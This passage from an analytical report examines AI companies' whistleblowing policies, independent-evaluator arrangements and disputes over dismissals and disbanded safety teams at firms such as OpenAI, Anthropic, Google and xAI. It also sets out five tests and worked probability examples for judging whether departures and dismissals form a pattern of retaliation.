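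OpenAI defines a safety concern broadly, as any good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm. An employee doesn't need to identify a broken law or predict 50 casualties, as she might have to under SB 53. But these concerns get a weaker response, which OpenAI states is "not considered a formal investigation". The compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. If they did, the team can close the matter. Otherwise it can take the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee.

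Suppose a tester reports that managers cut a model's biological-weapons test from four weeks to one. If the managers knowingly broke OpenAI's published safety framework, that is misconduct and OpenAI should investigate. If the framework sets no minimum length, Compliance may find that the right manager made the decision and had the facts, and close the case. This is defensible, because compliance officers usually can't judge how long such a test should take. But it means Compliance examines how managers reached a decision more than whether the decision was safe.

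The tester can bypass her own manager, but the policy gives her no separate way to report to the board. Compliance decides what to tell the directors, apart from the reports SB 53 requires large developers to share with them. This matters most when the complaint is about a senior executive, since Compliance staff ultimately work for the executives.

OpenAI also promises that staff can always report to an outside authority without telling the company first. Its examples are government agencies, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline. Outside the EU, it makes no such promise about reporting to journalists. OpenAI (2026) adds in a summary of the policy that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

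In the same policy, OpenAI asks staff to report one another for misconduct, including unauthorised disclosures to third parties, improper system access and "using non-approved communication channels". These are close to the accusations it made against three safety researchers that autumn, so OpenAI had general rules in writing well before it dismissed the researchers. But the policy doesn't list the approved channels or set out how staff may deal with outside evaluators.

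### Anthropic's channels and severance agreements

On a page updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists three channels for safety concerns. Staff can use an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework.

The anonymous channel is for reporting violations of the framework, so it becomes less useful when Anthropic weakens the framework. Before February 2026, an employee could have used it to report that the company was ignoring its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic then dropped those commitments, so continuing to train a model when it would previously have had to pause might no longer be a violation. An employee could still object in the general forum, but Anthropic describes only the channel for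 violations as anonymous.

In 2024, after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses. According to AIWI, Anthropic removed such clauses from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raise safety concerns.

Anthropic tied its non-disparagement clause to severance pay, which is less coercive than OpenAI's threat to equity that employees had already earned. But OpenAI released most former employees from its clause altogether, while Anthropic promised only not to enforce its clause over safety concerns. A former Anthropic employee who signed the clause and wants to criticise the company's military work, for example, would first have to decide whether that counts as a safety concern. A written release sent to everyone who signed would remove this doubt.

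### Five companies compared

Google, Meta and xAI have published less about how they treat staff who raise AI safety concerns. The fullest comparison is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of them from international standards, including the EU Whistleblower Directive, and added several about AI. It used published policies and companies' answers to a survey, and gave a zero where it found no information. These are some of the scores:

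| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several ways to report internally | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| An impartial person or team receives reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Anonymous reports, with a way to reply | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for complaints about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Covers former staff, contractors and others | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
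| Secrecy and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy is easy to find | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Overall, all 29 items | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

At least one of these scores looks wrong. OpenAI got a zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although its January policy describes it. The overall score is the average of five group averages, and this item is one of eight in its group, so changing the zero to a ten would raise OpenAI from 5.4 to about 5.6. But OpenAI also got full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, which its policy doesn't describe. The company may have described one in its survey answers. If it didn't, the two errors cancel out. Either way, the differences between the top three companies are too small to mean much.

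In its survey answers, Google described a generous policy that few outsiders can read. Google got full marks for protecting people who go public responsibly after other routes have failed, while OpenAI got 5 and the other three companies got 0. But the institute relied on Google's answers, and an employee would find it harder to hold Google to those than to a published policy.

Meta scored fairly well overall despite getting no points for limiting non-disparagement agreements. An average can hide such a problem because it combines that item with 28 others. Meta has enforced one of these agreements against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, who signed it when she left and later wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her case isn't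 about AI, but an AI researcher at Meta who is offered similar terms would have reason to take them seriously.

xAI keeps its policy private. Its explanation, in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), was that the policy "Only applies to xAI employees", which is true of many policies that other companies publish. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so the institute used its earlier answers. Its score of 1.0 is therefore good evidence that xAI discloses very little, but weak evidence of what it promises staff. Devin Kim's lawsuit might bring the policy itself into court.

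### The campaign for published policies

On 30 July 2025, AIWI began a campaign urging AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) listed more than 30 backers, including the AI scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Transparency International. At the time, OpenAI was the only frontier developer with a public policy. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

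In a survey published that November, the Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed Anthropic's policy as private. By early December Anthropic was preparing to publish it. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, welcomed the decision in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, particularly because Anthropic seemed to be acting without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal. But Anthropic did face some indirect pressure, since SB 53 was about to take effect and the EU's code of practice for AI developers gives publishing such a policy as an example of a healthy risk culture. The campaign probably helped too, though it's unclear from the timing how much.

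AI companies that support published whistleblowing policies don't always support whistleblower protection laws. The Information reports that several, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against such laws on the grounds that they might expose trade secrets. Anthropic did publicly endorse SB 53, which contains whistleblower protections.

Koch also wants "Level 2 transparency", which means publishing statistics on how often staff use a company's internal channels and what happens to their reports. These would be more informative than another policy document. If a company with 5,000 employees received two safety reports in a year, outsiders would want to know whether staff had few concerns or didn't trust the channel. If it received 80 and changed something after 30 of them, the channel would appear to work. All nine companies in the Index scored zero for measuring results this way.

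A staff survey would help to explain such numbers. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employer's policy. But AIWI supports whistleblowers and campaigns for them, so it may hear disproportionately from people with complaints, and its statement doesn't distinguish good employers from bad ones. The Index suggests a more useful test, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of a company's staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It lists no such survey for any company in its evidence on reporting culture.

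### Grades for what companies write

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed only the safety frameworks that 12 companies had published. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% if the framework didn't mention a practice to 100% if it met the highest standard. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

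The researchers treat "speak-up culture" as one part of risk culture, alongside the example that leaders set and staff's awareness of risk. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on risk culture as a whole. Risk culture is part of risk governance, on which Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. Companies got no credit for separate whistleblowing policies because the researchers read only the frameworks. They assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, so its score doesn't reflect the 2026 changes.

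xAI and Anthropic both scored 50% for addressing risk culture in their frameworks. Yet Kim alleges that his supervisor at xAI dismissed AI safety as useless. His allegation is unproven, but the same study gives another example of the gap between writing and practice. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. They warn that the opposite error is also possible, since a company may do more than it writes down.

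The Index is also meant to cover conduct. Seven experts read the evidence and graded each company on governance and accountability, a category that covers its whistleblowing record, its policies and its legal structure. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The experts chose their own weights, so the grades don't show how much whistleblowing counted.

The record of conduct depends on the quality of the public evidence. Kim sued xAI six days after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so his case did not affect the panel's F for xAI, and OpenAI's autumn dismissals came even later. Some entries are also weaker evidence than they seem. The list for Google includes a British sales employee who said the company had retaliated against her for whistleblowing, but an employment judge dismissed all three of her claims.

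The graders have interests too. OpenAI subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute in 2025, and also subpoenaed Encode, whose founder, Sneha Revanur, is on the panel. The institute says it chose panellists without conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether Revanur marked OpenAI down. The institute itself assigned the whistleblowing scores, which show little sign of bias against OpenAI, as it scored only slightly below Anthropic. The panel didn't favour xAI either, although Elon Musk had once given the institute money.

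### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator working inside a company might be able to report what happens there, which grades may not show. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies had committed in its framework to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced terms that partly provide for this.

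Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined scope of work. These organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

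Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The daily work is similar, but bank examiners have legal authority and the banks can't send them away, whereas METR depends on the continued cooperation of Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, though softening it too much would destroy the reputation that makes its reports useful.

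The right to redact matters most when the confidential detail is also the important one. Suppose an evaluator writes that a company switched off its monitoring during three training runs for a model. The company could reasonably hide the model's name. If it also hides the number of runs, readers can't tell whether this was a single lapse or a regular practice. Evaluators could limit this problem by marking every redaction and stating whether the hidden material makes the company look better or worse. Delaying a report can do similar damage, because a warning about a model is much less useful once the company has released the model.

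Embedded evaluators could still make retaliation disputes easier to resolve. If METR's staff had been able to read a disputed safety report when an employee wrote it, outsiders would depend less on what she and her manager remembered. METR's staff could also check whether the company fixed the problem she reported. But METR's expertise is in testing AI systems, and access to models and safety records wouldn't necessarily include the personnel files that show why someone lost her job.

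### Whether staff can speak freely to them

Evaluators also need to talk to employees, who know which documents to ask for. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* gives several reasons why employees may hold back. They may fear retaliation from colleagues as well as managers, or believe that nothing will change. They may also worry that a review showing that managers knew of a danger and did nothing could help prove the company negligent in court. A loyal employee might therefore stay quiet even if she isn't afraid of retaliation. However, employees in other industries have told reviewers about problems they hadn't shared with senior management.

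The paper recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. It also recommends security measures, such as logging the files reviewers open, limiting their access and escorting them. The logging can undermine the privacy of the interviews. If a reviewer interviews four people on Monday and opens an obscure test log on Tuesday, anyone reading the access records can guess that one of the four mentioned it. A company could reduce the risk by keeping those records with a small security team that is not allowed to share them with the managers under review.

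Staff also need to know that they are allowed to speak to people outside the company. The Index gave Anthropic full marks for protecting reports about AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators, and OpenAI none. OpenAI's zero seems too harsh, because its January policy does protect reports to regulators. But the policy doesn't list METR or the other assessors among the authorities it covers, so that protection doesn't extend to an employee who talks to them. If she tells them more than the company has authorised, the policy treats the disclosure as misconduct. OpenAI accepted in October that it should set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

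A short, clear rule could let any employee answer an assessor's questions about the agreed subject, and approach the assessor without asking a manager first. Permission to approach the assessor matters more, because an assessor who doesn't know that someone cancelled a test won't think to ask about it.

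## How to tell one person's account from a pattern

By late 2026 OpenAI had twice dismissed safety researchers for breaking information rules. It had also broken up several teams that worked on safety and lost many of its early safety staff to resignation. Critics often cite these events together as evidence that the company drives out people who worry about safety. This is a pattern claim, meaning that several cases share a cause in how an organisation is run. Retaliation by one vindictive manager would not be enough to establish it, though it could be true even if some of the people on the critics' list left for better pay.

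### Five tests

A claim about a pattern needs a clearly defined group. "OpenAI's safety staff on 1 January 2026" is clear enough because a personnel list would show who belonged to it. "People at OpenAI who cared about safety" is too vague because a critic could include anyone the company dismissed, and the company could exclude the same person.

Showing a pattern also requires a count of everyone in the group, including people who objected and kept their jobs, because a list of only the critics who lost their jobs can't show how dangerous it is to criticise an employer. For example, Evan Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and there is no sign that the company punished him.

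A comparison group shows what happens to similar people who stay quiet. If a company each year dismisses 5% of the researchers who speak up and 5% of those who don't, speaking up has no visible effect on dismissals.

The accounts should be independent, meaning the witnesses didn't get their information from one another. Four people testified that Sam Altman had misled them, but their accounts are only partly independent, since one of the four, Mira Murati, was the main source for the written case against him.

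The last requirement is a shared mechanism, such as a contract, a written order or one manager who made every decision. Cases that look similar can have unrelated causes unless a mechanism connects them. Once the mechanism is known, a few cases may be enough to establish a pattern. Outsiders learned more about how OpenAI treated departing staff from its standard exit letter than they could have from dozens of interviews.

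### Three dismissals among 200 staff

Imagine a company with 200 safety staff, 40 of whom are outspoken. It dismisses three people, and all three turn out to be outspoken. If it had picked them at random, the chance that the first was outspoken would be 40 in 200. That would leave 39 outspoken people among 199, and then 38 among 198:

40/200 × 39/199 × 38/198 ≈ 0.0075, or about 0.8%

That looks damning. But it depends on who counts as outspoken. If the 40 are people who criticised the company by name in public, a critic could reasonably widen the definition to include everyone who signed a staff letter about safety. If 120 people then qualify, the calculation becomes:

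120/200 × 119/199 × 118/198 ≈ 0.21, or about 21%

The company has dismissed the same three people, but the result is no longer remarkable. The choice of definition also matters in the real case, because 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development.

The 0.8% is the chance of this outcome if the company chose whom to dismiss at random, not the chance that it did. Companies don't dismiss people at random, and critics may break information rules more often than their colleagues do.

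The multiplication also treats the three dismissals as independent events. At OpenAI in 2026, the company attributed all three to an investigation's findings, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Suppose investigators at the invented company start with one employee picked at random and then look at the two colleagues he messages most. People tend to talk to those who share their views, so perhaps 80% of an outspoken person's close contacts are outspoken too. The chance that all three are outspoken is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 13%. That is 17 times the original figure, even though nobody has targeted critics.

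People also chose which shared trait to ask about after they knew who had been dismissed. The three might instead have all worked with outside evaluators, joined in the same year, reported to the same manager or opposed the same release, and any of these would have looked like the reason for their dismissal. Suppose there are 20 such traits, each shared by 40 of the 200 staff and unrelated to the others. The chance that three randomly chosen people share at least one of them is about 14%.

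A critic could avoid this problem by listing the employees she considers outspoken today, then tracking whom the company dismisses over the next three years. Suppose she lists 40 people and the company dismisses 15 employees after separate inquiries. About three of the 40 would be among them by chance, so finding 12 would all but rule out coincidence. She would still have to show that the 12 had not simply broken more rules than everyone else.

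### Why famous cases can't supply a base rate

The base rate of retaliation is how often it happens among everyone who raises a concern at work. People looking for that rate are most likely to borrow a figure from Beri and Baker's study of whistleblowers, published in March 2026. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases from between 1978 and 2020 at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers, and the other by Wikipedia. For each case, they read several news reports, interviews or academic papers and filled in 58 fields, which usually took between 90 minutes and three hours.

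The study found retaliation in 17 of the 30 cases and could not rule it out in three more, a range of 57–67%. Harassment was the most common form, at 27–37%. Unjust dismissal, the subject of most disputes at AI companies, occurred in only 20–30%. Whistleblowing harmed the person's career in about half the cases and helped it in at least 17%.

Beri and Baker sampled at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers, but punishment helps make a whistleblower famous enough to be listed. Suppose 10,000 employees report a problem and employers punish 1,000 of them. If 3% of the punished employees and 0.2% of the other 9,000 become well known, there will be 30 famous cases with retaliation and 18 without. Anyone sampling from those 48 cases would find retaliation in about 62% of them, which is within Beri and Baker's range, although the true rate was 10%.

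Their finding that whistleblowers tend to move from internal to external reports probably applies beyond famous cases, since they note that earlier research without the same bias towards famous cases found a similar pattern. Anyone counting retaliation cases should therefore record a person's first report as well as the last, because the employer may have punished her for a leak to a newspaper or for a memo she sent her manager a year earlier.

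Surveys of ordinary employees aren't limited to famous cases, but they have other problems. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey* questioned 75,495 workers in 42 countries in 2022 and 2023. In the median country, 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as retaliation, which may make the figure too high. But the survey covered only people with jobs, so it missed those who had been fired for reporting and were still out of work. The initiative's American survey, described in *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), put the rate at 44%, twice the 22% it had found in 2013. Employers may have become much harsher, or employees may have become more willing to call harsh treatment retaliation.

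*Whistle-blowers face retaliation* reports a far lower figure from a survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct. Marcia Miceli of Ohio State University, one of the researchers, said about 8% had experienced retaliation. Reporting problems is an auditor's job, so managers may resent it less. An AI safety tester is in a similar position when she reports a failed test, though perhaps not when she tells the public that her company is reckless. Estimates range from 8% to 67% depending on whom the researchers asked, so no single figure is a sound starting point for judging a dispute at OpenAI or xAI.

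### The 2024 count of departed safety staff

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo gave the best-known count of departures from OpenAI. He said that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He described people leaving steadily over the year, "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

This claim does better on the five tests than most about OpenAI. The group is roughly defined, though Kokotajlo decided who belonged to it and published no list. He left in April, so he presumably relied on former colleagues for the later departures. But Goldman named ten people who had left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, so outsiders can check most of the 14 departures.

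The comparison has to come from elsewhere. SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, found that 67% of OpenAI's hires were still there after two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 64% at Meta. If people left OpenAI at a constant rate, it would lose about one in eight over eight months, or roughly four of the 30. SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at a dozen large technology companies at about 9%. If that is a yearly rate, about two of the 30 would be expected to leave in eight months.

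OpenAI lost about 14, so ordinary turnover is a poor explanation. The comparison is rough, because LinkedIn profiles contain errors and the 67% describes new hires in every kind of job. The departures also weren't fully independent, since researchers often follow a leader they admire and both leaders of the superalignment team left in May. Even so, the gap between four and 14 is hard to explain without some cause particular to the group.

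Pay is one possible explanation for the safety staff's departures from OpenAI. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and Anthropic could offer shares in a younger company whose value might rise faster. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI later offered retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees' stock options vest sooner. But pay should have tempted OpenAI's other researchers too. It would be a good explanation if they left at about the same rate as the safety staff in 2024, but a bad one if only a tenth of them left. OpenAI's personnel records would show how many did.

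Kokotajlo attributed the resignations to the company marginalising people who worried about AGI. He said there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about its risks, and that communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what could be published. Goldman reported that Kokotajlo couldn't speak to the reasons for every resignation. When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned that October, he cited limits on publishing as one of his reasons, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. A second person describing the same problem is stronger evidence of a pattern than another name on the list of leavers. OpenAI's rules for reviewing research, with examples of what it blocked, would be stronger evidence still.

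Even if Kokotajlo was right that OpenAI became a worse place to do safety research and that safety researchers left, a count of resignations can't show that OpenAI retaliated against anyone. Both changes would still matter a great deal to anyone relying on the company's safety claims.

Recent departures from Google DeepMind suggest that an AI company can lose many staff for reasons other than retaliation. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) draws on an analysis of 20,900 researchers and engineers by the data company Zeki. In the spring of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left, and by the summer of 2026 only about two. For 2025 the ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic, though fast-growing companies have high ratios partly because they hire so many people. Current and former DeepMind staff blamed cash offers from rivals, low morale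 and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Zeki's researchers added that DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing may have put scientists off. Such rules can drive away people who study protein folding as well as people who study catastrophic risk.

Counts of departures also tend to leave out people who come back. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left in November 2024 and co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines. She left that company in the summer of 2026, saying that being a co-founder was affecting her health. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) relays a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve its successors. She was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, and nobody has suggested that the company was punishing critics.

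### The disbanded teams

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024 and moved the remaining members into other research. It disbanded its AGI readiness team in October 2024, when Brundage resigned. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and transferred the team's seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In July it put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left.

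Two TNW articles are inconsistent about which teams count as disbanded OpenAI safety teams. *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, from July 2026, includes mission alignment in "a pattern of disbandments" and calls it superalignment's successor. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, published the following month, counts three safety structures that OpenAI had taken apart and leaves mission alignment out. Platformer describes mission alignment's purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission, which differs from superalignment's technical work. Whether the team belongs on the list is debatable, but a writer shouldn't include or omit it to reach a preferred total.

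A fair count would also include the teams OpenAI created. In the previous three years, it had started both mission alignment and Preparedness, which assesses catastrophic risks. A company that often starts and closes teams will have a long list of closures even if the number of people working on safety never falls. The number of people working on safety each year would be a much better measure.

Safety teams were not the only part of OpenAI to be reorganised. In 2026 the company closed its Sora video app, and Altman told staff to drop what he called side quests. TNW cites a Business Insider count of 12 executives who had left by August, including the chief revenue officer. To show that OpenAI singled out safety teams, someone would have to compare the share of safety teams it closed with the share of other teams it closed.

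The cases here share a mechanism that OpenAI has described openly. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in July that safety work should be part of developing new models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about them. That aim is sensible because a separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished. But a safety team that reports to the head of research is less independent and has less power to delay what the research team has built, as critics of the change told TNW. Someone can think OpenAI made the wrong choice without thinking it was punishing anyone.

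### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Other outlets repeated the story. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for the earlier version of its article and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

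TNW added OpenAI's denial to its article but left the rest unchanged. It noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that OpenAI did not dispute the newspaper's account that senior staff in existing teams take charge of areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. CTech, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended a restructuring that he said would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

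The two sides agree that responsibility for catastrophic risk is divided by subject, that the people in charge of each subject report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether the people who do this work are still a team. The change may also have been smaller than it sounded, because an OpenAI spokesperson had told Obsolete in April 2025 that preparedness work was already spread across several teams. Lists of the team's members and their managers in June and September 2026 would settle most of the disagreement.

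OpenAI's Preparedness team lost three leaders in two years, which would weaken most teams. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to research on reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became, in his own words, an intern on a healthcare team. Scandinaro led the team for about five months before he moved to work on AI that improves itself. But all three men took other jobs at OpenAI, and none appears to have said that the company moved him for raising a concern.

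A careful list of disbanded safety teams should therefore mark Preparedness as disputed. Many readers will have seen the first version of the story and missed the correction, so the disbanding will probably keep appearing in such lists as fact.

### People nobody can count

Every count of this kind leaves out people who signed secrecy agreements, settled a claim or feared for their careers. It may also include dismissals that the company had a good reason for but can't explain publicly, because the details would expose a colleague who complained, reveal the secret that the employee leaked, or invite a lawsuit.

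Settlements and private company evidence can leave an outsider with very little to go on. Suppose a company dismisses 12 people soon after they raise safety concerns. Eight sign settlements and say nothing, and four go to the press. The company has private proof that two of those four committed serious misconduct and would have lost their jobs anyway. The public sees four apparent cases of retaliation. The true number could be as low as two, if all eight who settled also deserved dismissal, or as high as ten, if none of them did.

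Neither critics nor companies should get credit for evidence that nobody can see. A critic can treat each silent former employee as another victim, and a company can hint at misconduct that it never has to prove. Readers may be tempted to correct only for the bias they already believe in.

In May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it, so anyone it had punished and then silenced had one less reason to stay quiet. Several former employees spoke out over the following months, but mainly about the company's direction. The best-known account of a dismissal came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had refused to sign the promise. This is only modest evidence against a large number of hidden retaliatory dismissals before that date, because confidentiality rules still applied and many former employees still had friends at the company and owned shares in it.

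Companies could reduce the other bias without naming anyone. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative recommends that employers regularly give their staff summary figures on reports of wrongdoing and the discipline that followed. An AI company could similarly tell the public how many people it dismissed each year for mishandling information, how many of them worked on safety, and how many had raised a concern in the previous 12 months. The initiative's earlier research suggests that 12 months is about the right period, since retaliation tends to begin within three weeks of a report and can continue for a year or longer. If a company dismissed only three people in a year, the figures might identify them, so it would be better for an independent reviewer to read the files and publish a conclusion.

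### Grading the disputes

The table applies the five tests to the main disputes from 2020 to 2026. "Yes" means the public evidence meets the test, "partly" means it meets some of the test, and "no" means it falls well short or doesn't exist. The grades measure how well each dispute supports a claim about a pattern. Devin Kim may be right about why xAI dismissed him, but one dismissal can't show how xAI treats critics in general.

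A "yes" for mechanism means that something connects the cases, though it need not be hostility to critics. OpenAI's closures of safety teams get a "yes" because its policy of integrating safety with research could explain most of them. The exit agreements are the strongest evidence of a pattern because the threat was in a standard document, and a comparison group matters less when a company has written its rule down.

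| Claim | Defined group | Full count | Comparison group | Independent accounts | Shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google forced out the leaders of its Ethical AI team for criticising it, 2020–21 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Altman repeatedly misled directors and executives, to 2023 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI dismissed researchers for raising security concerns, April 2024 | No | No | No | No | Partly |
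| OpenAI threatened leavers' equity to keep them quiet, to May 2024 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI drove out its AGI safety staff, 2024 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| OpenAI used subpoenas to burden its critics, 2025 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI dismissed Kim for his safety warnings, 2025 | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister for opposing adult mode, 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
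| OpenAI has been dismantling its safety teams, 2024–26 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI companies push out staff who worry about safety, as the 2026 resignations are said to show | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| OpenAI dismissed three researchers for being outspoken, autumn 2026 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
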